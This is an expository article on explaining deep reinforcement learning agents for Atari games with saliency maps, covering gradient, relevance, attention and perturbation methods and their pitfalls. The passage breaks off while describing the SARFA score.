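# Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Saliency and Importance Maps

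## Trained agents and what a saliency map says about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and collecting rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights until its actions earn a high total reward. The trained network may play a game very well, but nobody can tell from its weights why it chooses its actions, and watching it play often leaves several possible explanations.

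A saliency map, or importance map, scores each part of the agent's input by how much it affects a chosen output of the network. Researchers usually overlay the scores on the input image as a heat map. If the ball lights up in a frame of the video game Pong, its pixels strongly affect the chosen output.

Saliency maps came from research on image classifiers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 32 works up to 2024 that apply them to agents, and most of the experiments used Atari 2600 games. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) classes them as feature-level explanations because they concern parts of a single observation. Other methods identify the decisive moments in a game or the most influential training data, or replace the network with a policy that people can read directly.

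### Pong in the terms of reinforcement learning

Pong is a video game version of table tennis. According to the *Pong* page from the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the standard research version, the agent moves the right paddle, the computer moves the left one, and each side tries to send the ball past the other's paddle. The first side to reach 21 points wins.

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and chooses an action. Pong has six actions: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire and left with fire. (Right and left on the joystick move the paddle up and down.) The game then returns a reward equal to the change in score: +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 on the great majority of steps. One complete game is an episode, and its total reward lies between −21 and +21. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement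 Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) reported scores of −20.4 for random play, −3 for an expert human and 20 for their trained agent.

Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

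The agent's policy is its rule for turning an observation into probabilities over the actions. Its value, V(s), is its estimate of the return from situation s if it keeps following that policy. Its Q-value, Q(s, a), is its estimate of the return if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. While the ball moves away from the agent's paddle, the six Q-values should be close together, because the agent has time to correct any single move. When the ball is about to reach the paddle's edge, the Q-values spread apart because one wrong move can lose the point.

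Breakout, the other game that recurs in this literature, has no opponent. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page lists four actions and five lives, with points that depend on brick colour. A ball that breaks through the wall can bounce around behind it and destroy bricks without the player's help, so digging a tunnel is an effective way to score.

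### From frames to outputs

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave their 2013 network the last four frames together. They converted each 210 × 160 colour frame to greyscale, then shrank and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels, so the network received 28,224 numbers at a time. The agent chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between. In Space Invaders this made the enemy lasers invisible, because they blink in time with the skipped frames, and the researchers had to switch to every third frame. A saliency map cannot assign importance to an object that preprocessing has removed from the input.

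The network is convolutional. Its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, producing 16 grids of 20 × 20 numbers. The second has 32 filters and produces 32 grids of 9 × 9. The next layer combines these into 256 numbers, and the last layer turns those into one Q-value for each action, so a single pass through the network produces all six Q-values for Pong.

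Many later agents output a policy and a value instead. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) typically uses a network in which both outputs share every earlier layer. The policy output starts as one raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

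A handful of training algorithms account for most of the agents in this literature:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to predict Q-values. It moves each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value at the next step, and the agent plays the action with the highest prediction.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy, the "actor", alongside a value estimate, the "critic", on many copies of the game in parallel. Actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more probable. A2C is the synchronous version.
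- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, also learns a policy with the help of a value estimate. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old level in one round of updates; a typical limit is 20 per cent.

A saliency map explains one of the agent's outputs, so the maps available depend on the algorithm used to train it. A DQN agent outputs only Q-values, while A3C and PPO agents output policy logits and a state value.

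### Why Atari became the test bed

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, released the software that turned Atari games into standard reinforcement learning problems. They wanted varied, interesting tasks made by an independent party, so that researchers could not tailor the tests to their methods. The Atari 2600 had over 500 games, each with a ready-made score, and the machine is so simple that a modern computer can emulate it at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. DQN's success at learning from raw pixels then drew wide attention to the platform. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that research groups had come to evaluate agents in different ways, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that DQN used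 the same architecture and training procedure for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. "The Pong agent" and "the Breakout agent" are therefore separate networks.

The games also suit research on explanation because they contain few objects, and a viewer can name them all and knows roughly which ones ought to matter. The emulator can save and restore its state, so a researcher can return to the same instant of play, change one thing and compare the results.

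The original games are entirely deterministic, and the Farama Foundation warns that an agent could reach top scores by memorising a sequence of actions while ignoring the screen. Current versions guard against this with "sticky actions". In Pong, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25, regardless of what the agent has just chosen. An agent trained without such a safeguard may rely more on a memorised routine than on the screen, which could explain an odd saliency map.

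### One frame, several maps

A saliency map shows which parts of a frame affect one output of a network, and different outputs can depend on different parts. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) computed two maps for every frame of play by A3C agents, one for the policy and one for the value. The two maps generally highlighted very different regions. In Space Invaders, for example, the policy map highlighted a particular alien as the agent began to aim, while the value map still marked an alien the agent had just destroyed. Once the agent fired, the value map marked the new target, where the next reward was due.

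Suppose that in one frame of Pong the Q-values are 0.6 for up, 0.1 for staying put and −0.7 for down, and that blurring the opponent's paddle lowers all three by 0.3. A map of the value and a map of the Q-value for up will both mark the paddle. But up is still the best action by the same margin, so a map of the advantage will not mark it. Someone who saw only the value map might conclude that the opponent's position guides the agent's moves, when in this frame it affects only the agent's estimate of future reward.

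The works that Saulières reviews explain different outputs of the agent. Among methods that alter the input, some explain the policy and the value, others the Q-values, and one the advantage. The choice between logits and probabilities also matters. A blur that raises every logit equally does not change the agent's behaviour, but a map built from the logits, such as the one Greydanus and colleagues use, will still highlight the blurred region. Two maps of the same frame can therefore differ and both be correct, and a map is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which output it explains.

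### How an agent differs from an image classifier

Saliency methods can be applied to trained agents as well as classifiers, but the resulting maps are harder to judge for agents. If a classifier detects robins in photographs, hiding the robin should change its output and hiding the background should not. Anyone can check a saliency map against that expectation because the label determines what the right answer depends on. Pong provides a score instead of a label, and an agent can win points in many ways, some of which may need the opponent's position and some of which may not. When a map of a Pong agent does not highlight the opponent, the viewer therefore has no comparable standard for judging it.

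Saliency maps are harder to interpret for agents than for classifiers, partly because an agent's action helps determine its next input. If blurring the ball in one frame shifts the paddle by a few pixels, the agent returns the ball at a different angle and the rest of the rally changes. A map of a single frame records only the immediate change in output, so a region with a small score may alter the whole episode, and one with a large score may make no difference to the result.

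Rewards also come after a delay. In Pong, the agent plays the winning stroke well before it scores the point, and Mnih and colleagues note in the DQN paper that in other games thousands of steps can separate an action from its reward. During training, the agent has to work out which earlier events led to the reward, and it may credit events that only happened to accompany success. If a saliency map highlights a part of the screen that seems irrelevant, that part may therefore affect reward much later, or it may only have coincided with reward during training.

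### Four strengths of claim

Researchers often go straight from a saliency map to an explanation of the agent's behaviour, as Greydanus and colleagues did with the Pong agent they trained. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought that it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They changed their minds when they saw the maps. As the ball approached, nearly all the saliency was on the agent's own paddle and very little was on the ball; after the kill shot, it moved entirely to the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the determinism of the game with a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

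The most limited claim in that account is that the output is sensitive to a region of the frame. Blurring the patch around the paddle changes the logits more than blurring other patches does. This is a measurement for this network, this frame and this kind of blur.

Saying that the agent uses the paddle claims more than the map shows, because the map measures the importance of patches of pixels, not objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents in the same study seemed to locate Pac-Man by the corridors it had emptied of dots, and the character's own icon did not stand out in their maps. Dark regions need the same caution, because the method blurs only the current frame, while the Pong agent also has a memory that carries information from frame to frame. A low score on the ball could mean that the agent ignores it, or that its memory already holds the ball's path.

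A saliency map that highlights the paddle doesn't show what the agent uses the paddle's position for. The paddle would light up just as brightly whether the agent used its position to set the angle of the return or only to reach the ball. To tell which, a researcher has to move the paddle or the ball and see whether the agent restores the angle or only makes contact.

The strongest claim is that the agent is following a plan, such as preparing a kill shot over many frames. Evidence for a plan has to cover a stretch of time, showing that the agent keeps to its course while conditions allow and responds sensibly when interrupted. Greydanus and colleagues came nearest to this in Breakout, where the value map suddenly concentrated on the far left of the brick wall and stayed there for some 70 frames while the agent dug a tunnel. They describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode". That may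 be right, but the map explains the network's value estimate, and a network that had learned only that half-dug tunnels tend to precede many points would produce much the same map. The researchers also wrote that satisfying explanations will take "not one, but many techniques".

The researcher first chooses an output and computes a saliency map for it, then checks that the map reflects what the trained network has learned. One common check, described by Cheng and colleagues, removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the agent's performance drops. If the map passes, the researcher reads it, preferably over many frames, and writes down a claim no stronger than the evidence allows. Finally, the researcher changes the game in a way that could prove the claim wrong, for instance by moving the ball, or by hiding or freezing the opponent, and lets the agent play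 on.

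## Computing a map from gradients, relevance scores and attention layers

The simplest saliency map is the derivative of the chosen output with respect to each number in the input. For the 2013 DQN, that is 28,224 derivatives. If the derivative of the Q-value for "up" with respect to one pixel is 0.02, then brightening that pixel by 0.1 raises the Q-value by about 0.002. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives for the weights during training, can also compute the derivatives for all the input pixels in one pass. Researchers usually plot absolute values, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) does for a network that recognises cats. A bright spot then marks a pixel where a small change would change the output a lot, but the plot doesn't show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the output.

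### The first gradient maps of agents

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a variant of DQN whose upper layers split into two streams. One stream outputs the value of the state and the other outputs an advantage for each action. A last step combines them into Q-values:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′]

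Because the network computes V and A separately, the researchers could draw one gradient map from the absolute derivative of V and another from the absolute derivative of A for the best action. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly empty while the road ahead was clear, when steering hardly matters, and highlighted cars once they were immediately in front.

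A single map of a Q-value would probably have hidden this difference. When the team trained an ordinary network on the submarine game Seaquest, the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. Almost all of each Q-value is the same for every action, so its gradient map is likely to show mainly what affects the state value.

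Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used gradient maps to diagnose weak play. In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies and collects divers, but collecting divers earns a reward only after a long delay. In one frame the map highlighted a diver that the agent was shooting at, in another it highlighted both a diver and an enemy, and in a third it did not highlight the diver. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned what divers are for and sometimes treated them as enemies. The map shows only that the diver's pixels affected the network's estimate, and the evidence that the agent treated the diver as an enemy comes from its shooting at the diver.

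Zahavy and colleagues also found large gradients on the score digits in several games. In Breakout, the second screen looks like the first except for the score, and agents at the time got stuck at around 450 of the 896 available points. They suggested that the network had overfitted to the digits and so failed to recognise the new screen. They proposed training an agent without those pixels, which would test this explanation.

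### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas where nothing is happening. The network may actually depend on those pixels, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) offered another explanation in *SmoothGrad*: the derivatives change sharply over tiny distances. They changed a photograph in small steps into a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The classifier gave the right label at every step, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. Such networks contain many rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z), and a derivative jumps whenever a small change switches one on or off.

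SmoothGrad averages out the jumps. It makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map M for every copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest pictures with a noise level σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel value range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like, and they acknowledged that the sharpening might have some other cause. A SmoothGrad map is therefore easier to read than a plain one, but it may not be more faithful.

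The added noise also introduces its own error. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain values no real image can have, and puts the share of noise this adds to a map at up to 12.6 per cent. The error should be larger for Atari games than for photographs, because many Atari screens are largely black and half the random draws on a black pixel fall below zero.

### Flat outputs and integrated gradients

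A gradient can also miss an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny network with one input as an example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If an output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, its gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a gradient map marks x as irrelevant. But setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the output depends entirely on x. This problem is called saturation. SmoothGrad with a little noise does not help, because all the noisy copies also fall where the output is flat.

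Action probabilities saturate in the same way. The derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but about 0.001 when p = 0.999. A gradient map of the probability can therefore be nearly blank when the agent is most certain of its action, while a gradient map of the logit need not be.

Integrated gradients solve the problem by adding up gradients along a path. The researcher picks a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", often a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. The score of input i is

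IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

that is, the distance the input has moved times the average gradient along the way. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, which averages to ½, and ½ × 2 = 1. Integrated gradients thus credit x with the full change in output. In general the scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores really do add up to the difference.

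The baseline is the weak point of integrated gradients. Any pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. In Breakout, the tunnel through the brick wall is a black gap, so integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot mark it, however strongly the agent's value estimate depends on it. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied the method to agents that control simulated robot arms, and got better maps when the baseline was the average of all input images rather than black. An average Breakout frame still has some brick colour where the tunnel is, so the tunnel could receive a nonzero score with that baseline.

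Integrated gradients has a formal justification that other gradient methods lack, though it is weaker than it first appeared. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only method of its type with a short list of desirable properties. Others later found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved it unique under each of four sets of conditions. None of these proofs determines which baseline to use.

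### Grad-CAM

The methods so far go all the way back to the pixels. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last, and combines the grids that its filters have produced. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the chosen output y with respect to every cell of every grid Aᵏ.
2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each grid, which gives one weight per filter: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
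3. Add up the grids with these weights and set negative totals to zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

If two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and respond to a cell with 2 and 1, the cell scores 0.8. If they respond with 0 and 3, the cell scores −0.6 and the map shows nothing there. The researcher then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues worked with 14 × 14 grids, and the last convolutional layer of the 2013 DQN has only 9 × 9 cells, so one cell covers a patch of screen much bigger than the ball in Pong. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero. This makes sense for a classifier, where evidence against "cat" probably belongs to some other animal, but in a map of an agent's value estimate it may remove an approaching enemy.

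Step 2 causes a subtler problem. A robin's position in a picture hardly matters for classifying it, but a Breakout agent's action depends on where the ball is. If a filter responds to the ball, its response might raise the score for "right" when the ball is right of the paddle and lower it by the same amount when the ball is left. The gradients then average to zero and the filter gets no weight, so the map omits the ball even though it controls the agent's decision.

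### Gradient methods on Breakout and Seaquest agents

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compared these techniques on several agents, including A3C agents and agents related to the dueling network. It also tested guided backpropagation, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass.

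They considered the plain gradient poorly suited to debugging agents because it was so noisy. Guided backpropagation gave the steadiest maps from frame to frame and marked the most features. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer, although its inventors recommend the last. Even there, it often highlighted the background instead of the objects, and in Seaquest it missed both the oxygen bar and the divers the agent had collected.

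The researchers had hoped that Grad-CAM, which computes a separate map for each action, would highlight the fish an agent was about to shoot or avoid, but they found no visible relation between the map and the chosen action. They suspected that the averaging had removed the differences, which would be consistent with the Breakout example above. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain a single move.

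The maps were much more useful for finding programming errors. One Seaquest agent scored a respectable 3,000 to 3,500 points, so its score gave no sign of a bug. Guided backpropagation showed orderly gradients in the advantage stream but strong, chaotic ones in the value stream. Rosynski and colleagues then found a wrongly connected layer there and a mistake in how the streams were merged. Another agent kept its submarine at one depth and shot at whatever came along. Its maps showed strong gradients on fish at that depth and hardly any on the others, so they predicted that it would cope badly if the fish changed course.

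What a map shows can also depend on how long the agent has trained. A variant of Grad-CAM that also discards negative signals highlighted objects after 325 training episodes, while the agent's rewards showed signs of learning only after about 1,500. Oddly, the same variant showed nothing once the agent was fully trained.

Researchers disagree about how far guided backpropagation can be trusted. Tests that randomise the weights of image classifiers suggested that it mostly reproduces the edges in the input, whatever the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues reject this for agents, but they judged by how trained agents' maps looked and did not randomise any weights. An edge detector would also produce steady maps that outline every object on an Atari screen, so steadiness is weak evidence that the maps reflect what an agent has learned.

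### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a quantity to divide among the inputs. If the Q-value for "up" is 0.6, then 0.6 units of relevance start at that output and move back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the neurons i below it in proportion to what they contributed:

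Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and the sum over k includes all the neurons that feed j. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the relevances in every layer add up to the output score. The pixel scores therefore add up to it too. Pixels with positive scores raised the output, and those with negative scores lowered it.

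The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so a neuron with relevance 1 would pass back 30 and −29. A common remedy, used in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, adds a small number ε to the absolute value of the denominator. With ε = 1, the two shares shrink to about 2.7 and −2.6. Their sum is only about 0.09, so most of the relevance at this neuron disappears and conservation holds only approximately.

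*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applied LRP to DQN agents, using a rule that passes relevance only along positive contributions. As with integrated gradients, black pixels were a problem, because a pixel with value zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance. For the first layer, the researchers therefore used a rule based on the squared weights, which ignores pixel brightness. Both rules affect the final map, though the researchers chose them and they are not part of the agent.

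Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection to LRP. They built two small networks that give the same output for every input, and LRP assigned them different scores. Two agents that play identically in every situation could therefore get different maps, which cannot happen with plain or integrated gradients. This is a problem if the map is supposed to show how the output depends on the screen, but it matters less when comparing one network at different stages of training.

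LRP remains popular because its maps are sharp. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used it as their main method for measuring how much relevance falls on each object, because it concentrates relevance on objects better than gradients do. They repeated their key results with gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps, a sensible precaution when no method is clearly the right one.

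### Agents with built-in attention

All these methods explain an already trained network. An alternative is to build an agent that produces a map as it plays. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* with an attention layer, which gives each location on the screen a weight and passes on a weighted sum.

In their agent, convolutional layers and a memory turn the screen into a grid, with two lists of numbers at each location: a key, which describes what is there, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. (This "value" has nothing to do with the estimate of future reward.) A second memory, which tracks the course of the game, issues a query q. The agent then compares the query with every key, converts the results to weights with a softmax, and adds up the values:

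score at location i = q · keyᵢ

weights = softmax(scores)

answer = Σᵢ weightᵢ × valueᵢ

The agent issues four queries at each step, and each produces a map of weights. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 407 per cent of the human level, compared with 285 per cent for the better of two comparable agents without attention, so the design did not reduce performance. The maps usually marked the player, the enemies and the score. In Breakout, attention focused on a point along the ball's path, and the agent moved once the ball had passed that point.

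To check whether the marked objects influenced the agent, the researchers pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest picture at a time and place where none appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. Since the fish existed only in the picture, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to what it attends to, at least for this kind of object, but it does not establish that influence is proportional to attention weight.

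A high attention weight may not mean that a location influenced the action. If the later layers make no use of the value at a location, a weight of 0.9 there has no effect, while a weight of 0.1 elsewhere may determine the action. Softmax weights also have to add up to 1, so some location gets a high weight even when nothing on the screen matters. Information can also take other routes. In the agent from Mott and colleagues, the memory also receives the previous action and reward, and the grid itself carries information over from earlier frames. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same objection to attention in translation networks, where information can bypass the attention layer through the memory. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps do not necessarily explain a decision fully.

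Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, looked for the smallest change that would give an ordinary agent such a map. They inserted an attention module between the convolutional and later layers of a standard network and trained the modified network with PPO on six games, five times per game. Its scores were close to those of the unmodified network, for instance 624 against 618 in Breakout and 6,634 against 6,949 in Beam Rider. The attention weights do not have to add up to 1, and forcing them to a fixed total lowered the score in five of the six games.

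Nikulin and colleagues draw the map by shading the whole patch of screen that feeds each location, which makes the map blurry. A second design with smaller patches gave much sharper maps but earned less reward. The team also compared the maps with recordings of human players' gaze and found a match far better than chance. This makes the maps plausible to a viewer, but it is little evidence of faithfulness, because an agent may need different information from a person.

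### Access and cost

| Method | What the researcher needs | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | The weights and a noise level | About 50 times the plain gradient |
| Integrated gradients | The weights and a baseline | 20 to 300 times the plain gradient |
| Grad-CAM | The weights and a convolutional layer | One forward and part of a backward pass |
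| LRP | The weights, all activations and a rule for each layer | One forward and one special backward pass |
| Attention layer | Control over the design before training | Nothing beyond normal play |

Even 300 passes for a single frame are practical for networks as small as the Atari agents, though they add up over a whole game. Access to the agent is a harder limit than computation, because an attention layer can't help with an agent someone else has already trained without one, and the other five methods need access to the network's internals. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) avoids the need for internals by estimating the gradient from the outputs alone, without a backward pass. Blur-based maps such as those of Greydanus and colleagues also need only the outputs, and they use changes large enough to see instead of the tiny ones behind a gradient.

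## Computing a map by altering the input

Anyone who can run an agent can test what affects its output by changing part of the screen, running the network again and scoring the difference between the two outputs. The scores from many such changes form a perturbation map. The researcher must choose what replaces the original pixels and how to calculate the score, and either choice can change the map completely.

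### Blurring one point at a time

Greydanus and colleagues worked with agents that receive one 80 × 80 greyscale frame at a time. For each frame I, their method has five steps:

1. Run the network on the original frame and store the logits and the value.
2. Make a blurred copy A of the frame, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
3. Pick a point (i, j) and blend the copy into the original around it: I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.
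4. Run the network on I′ and score the difference from the stored outputs.
5. Repeat at every fifth pixel across and down, then enlarge the resulting 16 × 16 grid to the size of the screen.

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, shaped like a bell curve that peaks at (i, j) and has a variance of 25. If a pixel has a brightness of 1 in the original and 0.1 in the blurred copy, and the mask is 0.6 there, its new brightness is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

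The policy score adds up the squared changes in the logits ℓ over all actions a and halves the total. The value score does the same for the single number V:

S_policy(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (ℓₐ − ℓ′ₐ)²

S_value(i, j) = ½ (V − V′)²

The grid has 256 points, so mapping a frame takes 257 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered frame. The same runs produce both the policy map and the value map. A video of 2,000 frames, the length Greydanus and colleagues used, needs about 514,000 runs. Scoring every pixel would take 6,401 runs per frame, and they found that the coarser grid gave good maps.

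The coarse grid loses little because the blurred patches overlap. With a variance of 25 and a peak of 1, the mask has a value of 0.61 five pixels from the centre and 0.14 ten pixels away. When the ball in Pong is about to touch the paddle, a single patch covers both, so the map cannot show which of them caused the change.

The researchers preferred blur to the older practice of covering part of the image with a grey square. A square of constant colour removes information but also adds a colour and edges that were not in the picture. They suggest that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant. On an Atari screen, a grey square on a black background could look like a paddle or a brick. Blur mostly adds uncertainty about position. A blurred ball is still somewhere nearby, but the network has less information for locating it.

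They also suggested why these maps look cleaner than gradient maps. A gradient covers every possible way of changing the pixels, including many that would produce no recognisable picture, while the blur score approximates the derivative only in the direction from the sharp frame to the blurred one. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

The method gives similar maps for agents trained in the same way. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to PPO agents for six Atari games, with five agents per game that differed only in their random seed. Maps from different agents for the same image had an average correlation of 0.924. The agents may well have learned to use the same parts of the screen, but a method that responded mainly to the image and hardly to the network would also produce high correlations. Guo and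 colleagues also divided each map by its total so that its scores add up to 1. This makes maps easy to compare but hides their overall strength, so a frame in which no patch matters much can look as vivid as one in which the ball matters a great deal.

### A high score without a change in behaviour

Squaring the change in the value estimate removes its sign, so a patch gets the same score, 0.02, whether blurring it raises the estimate by 0.2 or lowers it by 0.2. Squaring also exaggerates large changes, since doubling a change quadruples its score.

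Greydanus and colleagues used the logits because they gave sharper maps than the action probabilities, but this choice creates a more serious problem. A shift shared by all the logits has no effect on behaviour, yet it can obscure a change that affects what the agent does.

Suppose an agent has three actions with logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Blurring patch X adds 5 to every logit. The policy score is ½ × (25 + 25 + 25) = 37.5, but the probabilities don't change. Blurring patch Y lowers only the first logit, from 2 to 1. The score is ½ × 1 = 0.5, but the probability of the first action falls from 0.665 to 0.422, and the second action becomes just as likely. On the map, X would be 75 times as bright as Y, although only Y affects what the agent does.

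Subtracting the average change from each logit before squaring would remove this fault. X would then score 0 and Y about 0.33. The problem is worse for Q-values, which tend to rise and fall together.

### Painting out whole objects

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) removed one object at a time from the input because they thought people reason about objects, such as ghosts and pellets, rather than patches of pixels. They also changed how to score the effect of each alteration.

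Their program finds the objects by template matching. It slides a small picture of, say, a ghost over the screen and computes how well the two match at each position. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018), a companion paper, gives the details. The researchers made the templates by hand and used a normalised correlation, which first subtracts the average brightness from both pictures. The technique is simple, but it suits Atari games, where a ghost consists of nearly the same pixels wherever it appears.

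The program then paints each object o over with the background colour and records the change in the Q-value of the action the agent chose:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without o, a)

If the Q-value for "right" is 10 and painting out a ghost raises it to 12, the ghost's score is w = 10 − 12 = −2. If painting out a power pellet lowers the Q-value to 9, the pellet's score is w = 10 − 9 = +1. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad". In a frame of Ms. Pac-Man where the agent turned right, a gradient map showed only a vague bright region, while the object map showed which objects mattered and how much.

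The signed score improves on the squared score because it distinguishes harmful objects from helpful ones. However, it measures an object's effect on only one action. A ghost on the left may lower the Q-value for "left" without changing the Q-value for "right", so if the agent turns right to avoid the ghost, the ghost gets a score near zero.

Object maps also take little computation. Iyer and colleagues estimate 2k runs for k objects, and k + 1 are enough if the program stores the result for the original frame. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an object. An object map cannot reveal that an agent relies on something that has no template, such as the emptied corridors that some Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to follow.

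The team also trained agents that receive the screen plus an extra input channel for each type of object, with a 1 wherever an object of that type is. Painting over the ghost on the screen does not fully remove it from these agents' input, because it remains in its own channel.

### Scoring only what bears on the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, kept altering one feature at a time but designed a new score, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). They start from a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move look worse, so both earlier methods mark it as important. The squared score also marks a black pawn on c6, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

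SARFA tries to exclude both pieces. It first converts the Q-values of all the actions into probabilities with a softmax and measures how far the probability of the chosen action â drops when the feature is altered:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Puri and colleagues call this specificity. Removing the white queen lowers all the Q-values by similar amounts, so the probabilities barely change and Δp is close to zero.

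The second part, relevance, concerns the other actions. The method leaves out â, applies the softmax to the remaining Q-values before and after the change, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two sets of probabilities. D is zero if the other actions keep their relative probabilities and grows as they move apart. A simple formula turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

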